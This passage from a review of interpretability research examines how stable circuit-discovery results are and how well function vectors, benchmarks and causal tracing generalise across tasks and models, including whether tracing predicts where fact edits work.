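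The bootstrap results show that circuits found on the original datasets depend heavily on which prompts those datasets contain. The circuits were much more stable on new datasets than on bootstrap resamples, although a resample is supposed to imitate a fresh sample. They also differed in quality. For IOI in Llama, circuits from the bootstrap disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. Redrawing alone is unlikely to cause such a large difference, so the original and generated datasets probably differed in some other way, such as their size or the kind of prompt. The comparison therefore doesn't show that redrawing prompts matters more than rewording them.

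The high overlap under paraphrase also seems to conflict with the evidence that circuits depend on the template. Wu and colleagues and Anani and colleagues both cite Méloux and colleagues as evidence that paraphrasing changes circuits markedly, although paraphrasing gave the highest average overlap of the three tests. The findings are compatible if each paraphrased dataset mixed several wordings. Averaging over similar mixtures would give a similar pooled circuit each time, even if every template had its own circuit. Rai and colleagues instead found a circuit for one variant at a time, and their variants included larger changes than a paraphrase. An overlap of 0.80 is therefore evidence that the average circuit is stable, but the model may still use different mechanisms for different wordings.

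Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose that researchers call a circuit stable only if its mean overlap across at least 100 resamples is above 0.8. Only GPT-2's agreement circuit meets this standard, and it has only one edge. The standard is harder to meet for small circuits, because replacing one edge in a circuit of seven lowers the overlap to 6/8, or 0.75, while replacing one in a circuit of 1,000 barely changes it. Many of the Llama circuits had fewer than 30 edges.

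Better approximations can remove only part of this instability, because some of it comes from how the model responds to different prompts. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of patching each edge on each prompt, and found that it varied widely across prompts. The gradient-based estimates varied even more relative to their averages, so the approximation adds to the variation.

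### Noise, swapped names and the choice of measure

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda used their 145 pairs of facts to repeat the causal tracing of GPT-2 XL, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. They found a clear peak around layer 16 when they corrupted the subject with noise, but the peak was barely visible when they replaced the subject with another one. Across different window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise.

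The choice of measure affected which part of the subject's name looked important. With swapped subjects, the total effect at the name's last token was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77. The middle tokens therefore had the larger effect when noise was combined with logit difference, whereas Meng and colleagues had located factual recall at the end of the name. Restoring several layers together also exaggerated the peak, which was 1.40 to 1.75 times the sum of the layers' separate effects.

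Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise puts the model into states that never occur in normal use, and looked for signs of this in IOI. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the right name give it 0.58 of their attention on average. Swapping the names preserved this pattern with the roles reversed, but noise left the heads dividing their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the earlier heads that direct the copying heads' attention recovered the whole logit difference after a swap but only 49% of it after noise. They call the evidence tentative and do not claim that results from noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave sharper localisation than noise.

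They advise swapping names where possible and using logit difference rather than probability, because probability can hide components that work against the right answer. After a swap, the right name had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. A head had to lower it by at least 0.027 to count as detected. One head known to oppose the right answer lowered it by only 0.022, so it was detected with logit difference but not with probability.

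They also recommend corrupting different words in turn. In IOI, they missed most of the three heads that copy the answer when they corrupted the second mention of the repeated name, but almost every technique found all three when they corrupted the first two names instead.

### Which setting changed the circuit

Méloux and colleagues extended these tests to whole circuits. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama, they ran the search in seven configurations and compared each resulting circuit with the median circuit of the set. The lowest overlap was 0.086, between circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared three. The difference in size explains part of the low overlap, which would have been only 10/28, or 0.36, even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one.

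The two configurations also differed in how they combined the prompts' scores and what they substituted for excluded edges. One took the median score and substituted values from a corrupted prompt, while the other summed the scores and substituted average values. A third configuration helps separate the effects of these changes because it summed the scores but used values from a corrupted prompt. Its circuit had 16 edges and an overlap of 0.571 (16/28) with the 28-edge circuit, so all 16 edges were also in the larger circuit. Changing only the replacement values therefore removed 12 edges and added none.

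The 16-edge circuit is contained in the 28-edge circuit, which shares three edges with the 10-edge circuit. The 10-edge and 16-edge circuits therefore share at most three edges, an overlap of at most 3/23, or 0.13. Their configurations differ only in whether they take the median or the sum, so this choice accounts for most of the change. All three circuits disagreed with the model on 19–20% of prompts, so their error rates give no reason to prefer one over the others.

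Méloux and colleagues also corrupted GPT-2 small's prompts with noise at nine strengths between 0.01 and 5. Stronger noise generally gave less stable and less faithful circuits. Above a strength of 0.5, however, the circuits became more stable even though they performed poorly, so stability alone doesn't show that a circuit is good. The relative variation in overlap and error peaked near 0.2, where the error was still fairly low. They suggest testing around this strength to expose unstable edges, though the best strength may differ in other models.

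Changing the search method can alter a circuit more than changing the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. For the same task, the two methods' circuits overlapped by 0.23 on average, counted in heads and MLP blocks. EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. A researcher who compared circuits from two papers that used different methods could easily mistake a difference in method for a difference between tasks.

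### Several circuits for one task

Sampling noise shrinks as the number of prompts grows. But if the model contains several circuits that do the task equally well, more prompts won't necessarily make the search find the same one each time. To separate these two causes of varying results, one can keep the prompts fixed and change only an arbitrary part of the search, such as its random starting point.

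Besides their search with a penalty on shared edges, Chen and colleagues ran 20 searches for IOI circuits in GPT-2 without the penalty, changing only the random start. The circuits averaged 987 edges and 99.95% accuracy. Only 20 edges appeared in all 20 circuits, and 6,560 appeared in at least one. The circuits contain about 19,740 edges in total, counting repeats, so an edge found by any search appeared in about three circuits on average.

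ACDC gave different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which it considered the heads within each layer. That order has no meaning in a transformer. Sampling noise can't explain either result, and the circuits' high accuracy makes it unlikely that most of the searches failed.

Chen and colleagues go further and argue that the alternative circuits are all active when the model runs normally. Their main accuracy test doesn't establish this. It sets everything outside the circuit to zero and checks whether the right name still ranks above the wrong one, which shows only what the circuit can do in isolation. One of their circuits scores 86.7% with just three edges, leading from the input through the first MLP block and head 7 of layer 10 to the output. Zhang and Nanda, following Wang and colleagues, list that head among those that work against the right answer in the full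 model. The head may succeed alone because it suppresses the repeated name more strongly than the right one. In any case, the three-edge circuit is a poor description of how GPT-2 normally picks the right name.

Méloux and colleagues are more cautious. They write that instability is consistent with there being several valid explanations, but that some of it may come from limited data or approximation error.

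### Whether a stable core survives

The estimators may cause some of the noise in these findings, since Wu and colleagues obtained equal or higher overlaps on redrawn data with a more exact scoring method. The edges that change may also be dispensable. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this second possibility in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. The model sees a random sequence of words, then some unrelated words, then the start of the sequence again, and must supply the next word. They varied how common the words were, using four frequency bands and one mixed condition. They ran ACDC on three draws of prompts per condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

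Circuits from the same band overlapped by an average of 0.80 in the smallest model and 0.39 in the largest. But when Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on another draw from its band, its average accuracy was between 99.0% and 101.7% of its accuracy on its own draw. Circuits that shared few edges therefore performed almost equally well.

The edges found in all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Adding the edges found in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in the four larger models. The core therefore consists of edges found in most searches, and keeping only the edges found in every search would discard much of it. A smaller test on subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

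To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy a word after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. The procedure correctly found different circuits that did not substitute for each other. In the main experiment, the circuits were not fully interchangeable across word-frequency bands. In the largest model, circuits found on common words scored 71.7% on rarer words, while circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on common ones. The researchers attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits.

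These results conflict less with those of Chen and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Chen and colleagues deny that IOI has an indispensable core, but their 20 circuits shared 11 edges even when they penalised overlap, and those 11 edges alone scored over 90%. The three-edge circuit comes from these 11. They argue that no single edge is essential because removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. They also found circuits that avoided all three edges, but only after splitting IOI by the order of the names. The three edges as a group therefore clearly matter for IOI as a whole, even if no single one is indispensable.

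A core can also be stable without being specific to the task. Li and Subramani found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in six tasks and five models. With EAP-IG, a median of 88.6% of the heads and MLP blocks in a prompt's circuit also appeared in at least half of the task's other circuits. But disabling a task's own recurring components lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than disabling another task's. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuits contained about 23 of the model's 234 components, almost all of them MLP blocks. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, so such circuits will overlap whatever the task. Individual neurons were more specific to the task, but only 3.9% of a prompt's neurons recurred this often.

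Comparing the scores of all edges avoids the cut-off. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, ranked every edge of Gemma-2-2B by importance for 64 kinds of addition problem, which differed in the number of digits in each operand. Sun then grouped the kinds whose rankings were correlated. Requiring a correlation of 0.4 produced one group, requiring 0.6 produced about five, and requiring nearly 1 left every kind in its own group. Whether the model has one addition circuit or many therefore depends on how similar two circuits must be to count as the same. However, the order of thousands of unimportant edges can influence rank correlation more than the few edges that matter.

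Most of this evidence comes from the same small suites whose results it casts doubt on. Méloux and colleagues used three standard tasks, Wu and colleagues tested their estimator on the same three, and Bayat Makou and colleagues relied mainly on one copying task. The evidence shows that a search can return different circuits for one task, but not how often this happens in other tasks or whether most circuits have a stable core.

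### Checks before calling a localisation stable

It is best to change one thing at a time and report the number of shared edges and the size of each circuit along with the overlap.

| What to change | What to keep fixed | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The sample, with at least 100 bootstrap resamples | Templates and settings | Mean overlap, its spread, and how often each circuit disagrees with the model |
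| The number of prompts | Templates and settings | Overlap that rises with more prompts, which points to sampling noise |
| The random start or the order of the search | Prompts and settings | Different circuits that perform equally well |
| The corruption, the corrupted word, the measure, the averaging rule and the replacement values, each in turn | Prompts and search method | Edges or layers that appear under only one choice |
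| The search method | Prompts and circuit size | More overlap for the same task than for different tasks |
| The prompts used for testing | The circuit | Whether a circuit from one run works on the prompts of another |

The transfer test should keep only the edges that the search selected. Many evaluations instead keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that doing so in the largest Pythia model raised the accuracy of the edges common to all five conditions by 85 percentage points.

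If the circuits differ but transfer well, the researcher can collect the edges found in most runs, then test how well those edges perform the task on their own and how disabling them affects an unrelated task. Any claim of stability should then cover only those edges. If the circuits differ and don't transfer, the researcher should report the range of circuits without choosing one as the model's mechanism. The compute needed for these checks depends on the method. The ACDC experiments on the copying task took about 736 GPU-hours, so 100 resamples are more practical with gradient-based searches.

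## Running a method on more tasks and more models

Even a circuit that still holds on new prompts and settings describes only how one model does one task. Running the same method on other tasks or models sometimes gives very different results from the first demonstration.

### Function vectors and task vectors

A language model can often work out a task from examples in its prompt. After "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", it will probably write "slow", although the prompt never mentions opposites. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for a vector inside the model that represents the task itself. They built one in five steps:

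1. Run the model on many prompts that contain examples of the task, and average each attention head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer demonstrate the task. Run these prompts while replacing one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. Average this rise over all the tasks and keep the heads with the largest effect. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they kept ten.
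4. Add up those heads' average outputs for one task. The sum is the task's function vector.
5. Add the vector to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt without examples, about a third of the way through the model.

The vector raised GPT-J's average accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5% to 57.5% across six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals. Todd and colleagues counted only test words that the model gets right after seeing ten examples, so the vector recovered a little over half of the accuracy that the ten examples give.

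Todd and colleagues called the six tasks representative, but they also tested 34 others, on which GPT-J averaged 46.1%. Llama 2 70B averaged 83.8% on the six and 74.2% on the 34. Over all 40 tasks, the averages are about 48% for GPT-J and 76% for Llama 2 70B, eight to ten points lower than on the six featured tasks. Changing the prompt format lowered GPT-J's average more. Across 20 other formats, it averaged 40.0% on the same six tasks, which Todd and colleagues describe as similar to the original result.

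Roee Hendel, Mor Geva and Amir Globerson published a simpler method in the same year. Their task vector is the whole residual stream at one layer, taken from the last token of a prompt with examples. Both methods change the residual stream *h* of a new prompt by the rule

$$h \leftarrow \alpha h + \lambda v$$

where *v* is the vector and λ its strength, normally 1. A function vector is added to what is already there (α = 1), while a task vector replaces it (α = 0).

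### From a handful of models to 36

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested function vectors on 11 tasks in 36 models from 14 families, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They also tested task vectors on most of the same models. For each model-task pair, they divided the accuracy with the vector by the accuracy with five examples in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of pairs whose ratio passed each threshold.

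| Method | Over 50% of five-example accuracy | Over 75% | Over 90% | Over 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The second row favors the method because it reports the best result over eight numbers of heads, eight strengths and every layer, with each score based on only 50 test words. In a 32-layer model, that is up to 2,048 combinations. Even so, about a quarter of the pairings failed to reach half of the five-example accuracy.

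Da Silva and colleagues conclude that neither method generalises. The evidence for this is strong at the 50% threshold but weaker at the higher ones, because the original GPT-J result would also have missed a 75% threshold on average. A suite with fewer translation tasks would probably have produced higher percentages, since eight of the 11 tasks are translation tasks, and four of those go from English into another language, where function vectors did badly in many models.

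Some of the original findings held. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. For antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation into English, function vectors generally worked best with few heads, as the original account predicts. But a small set of heads wasn't enough for every task and model. Translation out of English typically needed 64 or 128 heads. In Mistral 7B, the vector for capital cities had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's total.

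DoLa, a third method in the same study, did worse. It tries to make answers more factual by favouring words whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one. Its inventors reported results only for the Llama 1 family. Da Silva and colleagues ran it on ten models, and only Llama 1 7B and Pythia 6.9B improved clearly on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On a second benchmark, Pythia's accuracy fell from 51% to 48%. Part of Llama 1's published gain came from a scoring error. DoLa's inventors had reported a rise from 0.41 to 0.64 on one measure, but with correct scoring the model reached only 0.52.

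Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' sizes, architectures and training but found no general explanation for where the methods fail. For now, someone who wants to use a function vector in a new model has to test it there.

### Twelve tasks in six models

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) used fewer models but reported every task separately. Nadaf tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, with eight templates for each task. Nadaf made function vectors with a shorter procedure, subtracting the average activation on prompts without examples from the average on prompts with them.

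The steering scores below are the accuracy with the vector at its best layer and strength, averaged over the templates. In a second experiment, Nadaf patched the residual stream, one layer at a time, between runs steered with a vector from the right template and runs steered with a vector from another template. The patching score is the share of correct answers at the best layer. "I" marks the instruction-tuned models, and a dash marks a pair that Nadaf skipped.

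| Task | Steering, mean (range) | Gemma | Gemma I | Llama | Llama I | Mistral | Mistral I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | 0.96 (0.85–1.00) | 1 | 1 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Past tense | 0.91 (0.82–0.98) | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| English to Spanish | 0.86 (0.80–0.91) | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Antonym | 0.81 (0.74–0.88) | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 1 |
| Capital city | 0.67 (0.24–0.98) | 0.87 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0 |
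| First letter | 0.63 (0.36–0.78) | 1 | 1 | 0.93 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Colour of an object | 0.57 (0.36–0.72) | 0.47 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Category of a thing | 0.51 (0.09–0.90) | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper case | 0.47 (0.03–0.87) | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | – | 0.07 |
| Synonym | 0.43 (0.14–0.68) | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Reversed word | 0.13 (0.03–0.39) | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | – | – |
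| Flipped sentiment | 0.11 (0.05–0.20) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

The steering means have a standard deviation of 0.28 across tasks. This variation limits what a few tasks can show, and a later section has the calculation. Steering would have averaged 0.90 on a suite of plurals, past tenses and antonyms, but 0.22 on one of synonyms, reversed words and flipped sentiments. The choice of model mattered less, with averages over the 12 tasks ranging from 0.44 in the base Mistral to 0.76 in the instruction-tuned Gemma.

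Nadaf wrote down an expected range for each task before running any model, and all 12 means came out above their ranges. The upper-case task, intended as a negative control, had an expected accuracy of at most 0.05 but reached 0.47. Researchers who try to balance a suite by guessing which tasks are easy could be badly wrong.

The added tasks also overturned an earlier result. In a study of three tasks in one model, Nadaf had found a correlation of −0.572 between how similar two templates' vectors were and how well a vector transferred between the templates. With 12 tasks, the correlation ranged from −0.20 to +0.13 across models. Two of the three original tasks had barely worked, so the first correlation mostly reflected differences between tasks. In the larger study, the task explained 40–58% of the variation in transfer, and adding similarity explained at most 1.1 percentage points more.

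### What the patching scores support

Patching fully recovered first letters and past tenses in five of the six models, and plurals and antonyms in three each. It recovered flipped sentiment in none of the five models where Nadaf tried it. The paper also reports none of five for reversed words, but its table shows zeros for only three models and has no results for the other three.

Nadaf's rule was to skip any pair whose steering accuracy was 0.10 or lower. Ten of the 72 pairs have published accuracies below this threshold, but the table marks only five as skipped. Nadaf also mentions using 50 prompts per case, but each score seems to rest on only 15, because every score in the table is a multiple of one fifteenth. With 15 prompts, a method that succeeds 18% of the time would still score zero in about one of every 20 runs.

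Nadaf infers from the zeros that the hard tasks have no localised computation to recover. A simpler explanation for flipped sentiment is that no model scored above 5% with five examples in the prompt, so there was almost no behaviour to locate. The reversed-word result in the instruction-tuned Llama is a more interesting failure, because that model reversed 47% of words after seeing examples.

Nadaf also argues that tasks with strong steering are the ones that patching recovers. English to Spanish is an exception. In every model, its steering score is at least 0.80 and its patching recovery is at most 0.20. In the instruction-tuned Gemma, the capital cities task scored 0.98 for steering and zero for patching. A suite without these two tasks would have made the two measures appear to agree much more than they do.

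### A benchmark with unfamiliar tasks

Aaron Mueller and colleagues built *MIB* to compare many methods on the same tasks. They note that papers on circuit methods usually cover only one or two tasks and models. They chose indirect object identification (IOI) and two-digit arithmetic because many researchers had studied them. Methods developed on familiar tasks may improve only on those tasks, so they also chose two that almost no one had studied. One consists of multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"). The other is ARC, a set of school science questions divided into an easy part and a challenge part.

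The benchmark uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, plus a fifth model trained to contain a known IOI circuit. It leaves out many combinations of task and model. For example, GPT-2 small gets only 6% of the multiple-choice questions right, and tokenisation rules out arithmetic in Gemma and Qwen. That leaves 11 combinations, excluding the fifth model and counting the two halves of ARC as separate tasks. Llama is the only model used on every task.

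One track scores methods that find circuits. Mueller and colleagues measure the faithfulness of each method's circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and plot faithfulness against size. The score is the area between this curve and a constant faithfulness of 1, so 0 is best. The table gives the scores in Llama, with averages calculated from the published figures.

| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC easy | ARC challenge | Mean of all 11 | Mean of the 8 without ARC |
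|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Node patching with IG | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Node patching | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Information flow routes | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
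| Random circuits | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Two of the three gradient-based methods at the top are versions of EAP-IG. Both average gradients calculated at several points between the clean and corrupted runs, but one blends the inputs and the other the activations. Node patching scores whole heads and MLP blocks, so including a head or block also includes all of its outgoing edges. Information flow routes use no patching and keep an edge when one component's output resembles the next component's input.

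Scoring edges beat scoring nodes in all 11 combinations, both with and without averaging gradients, but the order of the top three methods varied. In Llama, the inputs version came first on IOI, the activations version on multiple choice, and plain EAP on ARC challenge. Including one unfamiliar dataset, ARC, in the average moves the activations version from the best of the three to the worst.

Patching every edge exactly, instead of estimating the effects, gave the best score on IOI in GPT-2 small, at 0.02 (lower is better). On the same task in Qwen, it scored 0.49. In the model with a known circuit, it ranked a true edge above a false one only 28% of the time, which is worse than random scoring. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given this slow method too few examples. Still, a researcher who tested only on IOI in GPT-2 small would have ranked it first, among five methods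 that scored between 0.02 and 0.03.

The other track tests methods for finding where a model stores a particular concept, such as the position of the right answer in a list. It adds questions about cities to the four tasks. Entrants propose a location for the concept, and patching that location shows whether the answer changes as it should. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the gradient-based search for directions described earlier, had the highest average over layers in all 16 comparisons on multiple choice, ARC and city facts. But DAS has an advantage, because it is the only method that learns its directions from the concept being sought.

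DAS lost its lead in arithmetic, where the concept was whether to carry a one. In Gemma every method performed at about chance, and in Llama the methods showed only faint signs of success. Either the models do not carry ones or they represent the carry in a form these methods miss. Sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express activations as a large set of features, did no better overall than the activations' ordinary dimensions.

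### Later entries to the benchmark

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes a competition in which three teams entered eight new circuit methods. On private test prompts, several matched or slightly beat the older methods, but the new methods have no results for most combinations of task and model. One team's methods, which combine the scores of several existing methods, have results for three of the 11 combinations.

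A method that scores whole paths through the model reached 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small (lower is better), where the older gradient methods scored 0.03. On IOI in Qwen, it scored 0.57, while the best older method scored 0.01. Another team used bootstrap resamples to remove edges whose effect changed sign between samples. Their method did well in eight of the nine task and model combinations they entered, but scored 0.45 on multiple choice in Llama, where plain EAP scored 0.09.

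Good methods are now hard to tell apart on IOI and arithmetic, because older methods already score close to zero on both. Multiple choice and ARC still separate methods. However, small differences on multiple choice mean little, because its private test set has only 50 questions and EAP-IG's score in Gemma went from 0.02 in the original results to 0.06 on that set.

### One pattern across retrieval tasks

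Variengien and Winsor (2025) had much more success in extending a finding in *Look Before You Leap*. They built ORION, a collection of 15 datasets in six domains: question answering, translation, factual recall, variable binding, pattern matching and code. Every prompt has a context and a request. The context might be a story about a vet called Christopher in Valencia, and the request might be to name the city. Within a dataset, any request makes sense with any context.

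This makes it possible to run the same experiment, which Variengien and Winsor call request-patching, on every task and model. The experiment copies the residual stream at the last token from a run on one prompt into a run on another, one layer at a time. For example, the first prompt might ask for the city in one story, and the second for the main character in a story about Bob in Paris. In Pythia-2.8b, patching before layer 13 has no effect, and the model answers "Bob". Patching after layer 27 makes it give the city from the first story. Patching around layers 15 and 16 makes it answer "Paris", which answers the first prompt's question about the second prompt's story. Variengien and Winsor infer that the middle layers process the request before later layers retrieve the answer.

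They tested 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters and kept the 106 pairs of model and task in which the model's accuracy was above 70%. In 98 of those pairs, the model gave the combined answer at least 70% of the probability it normally gives a right answer. The clearest exceptions were large models on the pattern-matching task, where the prompt lists pairs of random strings and the model has to complete a repeated pair.

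This is good evidence because the predicted answer is specific. A patch that merely damaged the model would be unlikely to make it produce "Paris", which is not the right answer to either prompt. The common scheme also gives the patch the same meaning in every dataset, so researchers can test the same claim in code and in translation. When researchers write each task separately, they have to choose a new corrupted prompt and a new measure each time, which makes it hard to tell whether two results agree.

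The claim covers only tasks that fit this scheme. The greater-than task has no separate request to move from one prompt to another, so the experiment has no predicted outcome there. The same is true of subject–verb agreement and of writing a summary. In a longer 2023 version of the paper, Variengien and Winsor list further requirements, including a one-token answer and exactly one entry in the context that fits the request. A retrieval question with two defensible answers therefore falls outside the scheme. They also wrote the datasets themselves, with help from ChatGPT, so 98 out of 106 is not an estimate of the success rate across all retrieval problems.

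The pattern also does not extend to individual components. In Pythia-2.8b, different attention heads retrieved the answer depending on superficial details of the prompt. Some contributed only when the city had a particular name, such as Cusco. So although Variengien and Winsor found the same division of labour between layers in most models, they did not find a single circuit, even for one task in one model.

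### Which findings widened and which narrowed

Broad findings survived the added tasks better than detailed ones. Request-patching held across domains and model families, scoring edges beat scoring nodes throughout MIB, and vectors taken from examples can trigger a task in many models. Three more specific claims had to be narrowed: that a few heads carry the task, that DoLa improves factual answers, and that a particular circuit method is the best. This is partly because a broad claim can be true in more ways. A test is easier to pass when researchers can choose the best of 32 layers than when they must fix ten heads in advance.

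The added tasks were also less varied than one would expect from their number. Nearly all have short answers, many passed the usual filter for model accuracy, and many come from the same lists. Da Silva and colleagues took their word pairs from the original studies of function and task vectors, and all six tasks that Todd and colleagues featured have a close counterpart among Nadaf's 12. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) scores heads on 37 tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection. Agreement between these studies is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had chosen their tasks independently.

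ARC is the main exception, because its questions come from school science rather than from interpretability researchers. The ranking of circuit methods also changed most on ARC. But its answers are single letters, so even the widest of these comparisons does not show how the methods would do on a task that takes a paragraph to answer.

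## Whether locating a fact shows where to edit it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to study factual recall and found the strongest average effects in early and middle MLP layers. They therefore edited facts there, for instance at layer 6 in GPT-J. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that the model stores facts in those layers and that one should edit a fact where the model stores it. But the tracing and editing results were both averages over many facts, and such averages can agree even if an individual fact's trace doesn't indicate where to edit it.

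### A test on 652 facts

Hase and colleagues tested the inference one fact at a time. If the inference is right, an edit at layer 6 should work best on facts whose traces show a strong effect at layer 6. They took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completes correctly. ROME and its successor MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers, can change facts by editing layers 4–9. But many of the 652 traces peaked elsewhere, such as in layers 1–3 or 16–20.

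They used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers and scored each edit by the fraction of the possible gain in the new answer's probability it achieved. For example, an edit that raised the probability from 0.02 to 0.90 would score 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90. The correlation between this score and the fact's tracing effect was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers.

They also measured how well the layer and the tracing effect predict the score. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance and the tracing effect 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing added only 0.1 percentage points.

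ROME averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from failures at layer 28. If one layer in nine scored about 0 and the rest about 1, the standard deviation would be √(1/9 × 8/9), or 0.31, close to the total of about 0.32 implied by the published regression errors. The 94.7% figure therefore doesn't show that choosing between layers 5 and 13 matters much. It also means that tracing had little variation left to explain within each layer.

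Scores with more room to vary provide a better test, but tracing added little there either. When Hase and colleagues scored ROME on rewordings of the prompt, the choice of layer to edit explained 27.9% of the variance, and tracing effects explained another 2.4 percentage points. Even that gain may not favour tracing, because their regression allowed stronger tracing effects to go with better editing at one layer and worse editing at another. At most layers, ROME did slightly worse on facts with stronger tracing effects, as measured by an average of three editing scores.

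### Four other editing problems

Tracing restores a right answer, so it may be a poor match for replacing a fact, which installs a wrong one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing problems. The table uses their example prompt, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", and covers four editing methods: ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning one layer, and fine-tuning five neighbouring layers.

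| Problem | Aim of the edit | Variance explained by layer | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem | Answer "Sweden" | 68–95% | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer that the model gives when noise blurs the subject | 7–75% | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 64–93% | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 38–91% | 1.1 points |
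| Fact forcing | Answer "Spain" even when noise blurs the subject | 35–70% | 3.2 points |

Tracing was most informative for fact forcing, the editing task that most resembles it but has little practical use. Even for that task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

The result also held under several other checks. Hase and colleagues repeated the original problem and fact forcing on GPT-2 XL, where tracing added at most about 2 points. On the zsRE questions, tracing alone explained 4.2% of the variance in ROME's score, compared with 79.5% for the layer. Localising facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them predicted edit success no better. The model might also spread each fact so widely that any layer holds part of it, so they looked separately at 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers. For these facts,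 tracing added only 0.2 points for ROME.

### What this refutes

These experiments show that a fact's causal trace doesn't indicate which MLP layer to edit, at least for short factual prompts in these two models. MLP outputs at the subject's last token may still carry the fact when the model runs normally, and Hase and colleagues accept that they do. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model accumulates across many others. Dormant pathways, as in the subspace patching illusion, could also explain why edits work in layers other than those the trace identifies.

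The experiments mainly tested differences between facts, so the average trace may still indicate a good default layer. Checking this would require editing at several layers in each model.

Another problem with tracing a single fact is that the layer it points to can depend on the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced "Paris" to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third wording. For the Space Needle, two wordings gave layers 18 and 14. Two facts are too few to show how common such shifts are.

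Researchers still use tracing to choose layers. *Moir* (2026) does so for six models, and notes that the peak in Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared layers chosen by tracing with the last three layers of Gemma 3. The traced layers scored 95.22 on the edited facts, against 94.77 for the last three, and 75.01 against 70.90 on a finer test of generalisation. However, the last layers are a weak baseline, and comparing with a fixed block of early or middle layers would better test whether tracing helps. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) proposes choosing layers from gradients instead.

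### Editing the layers that look facts up

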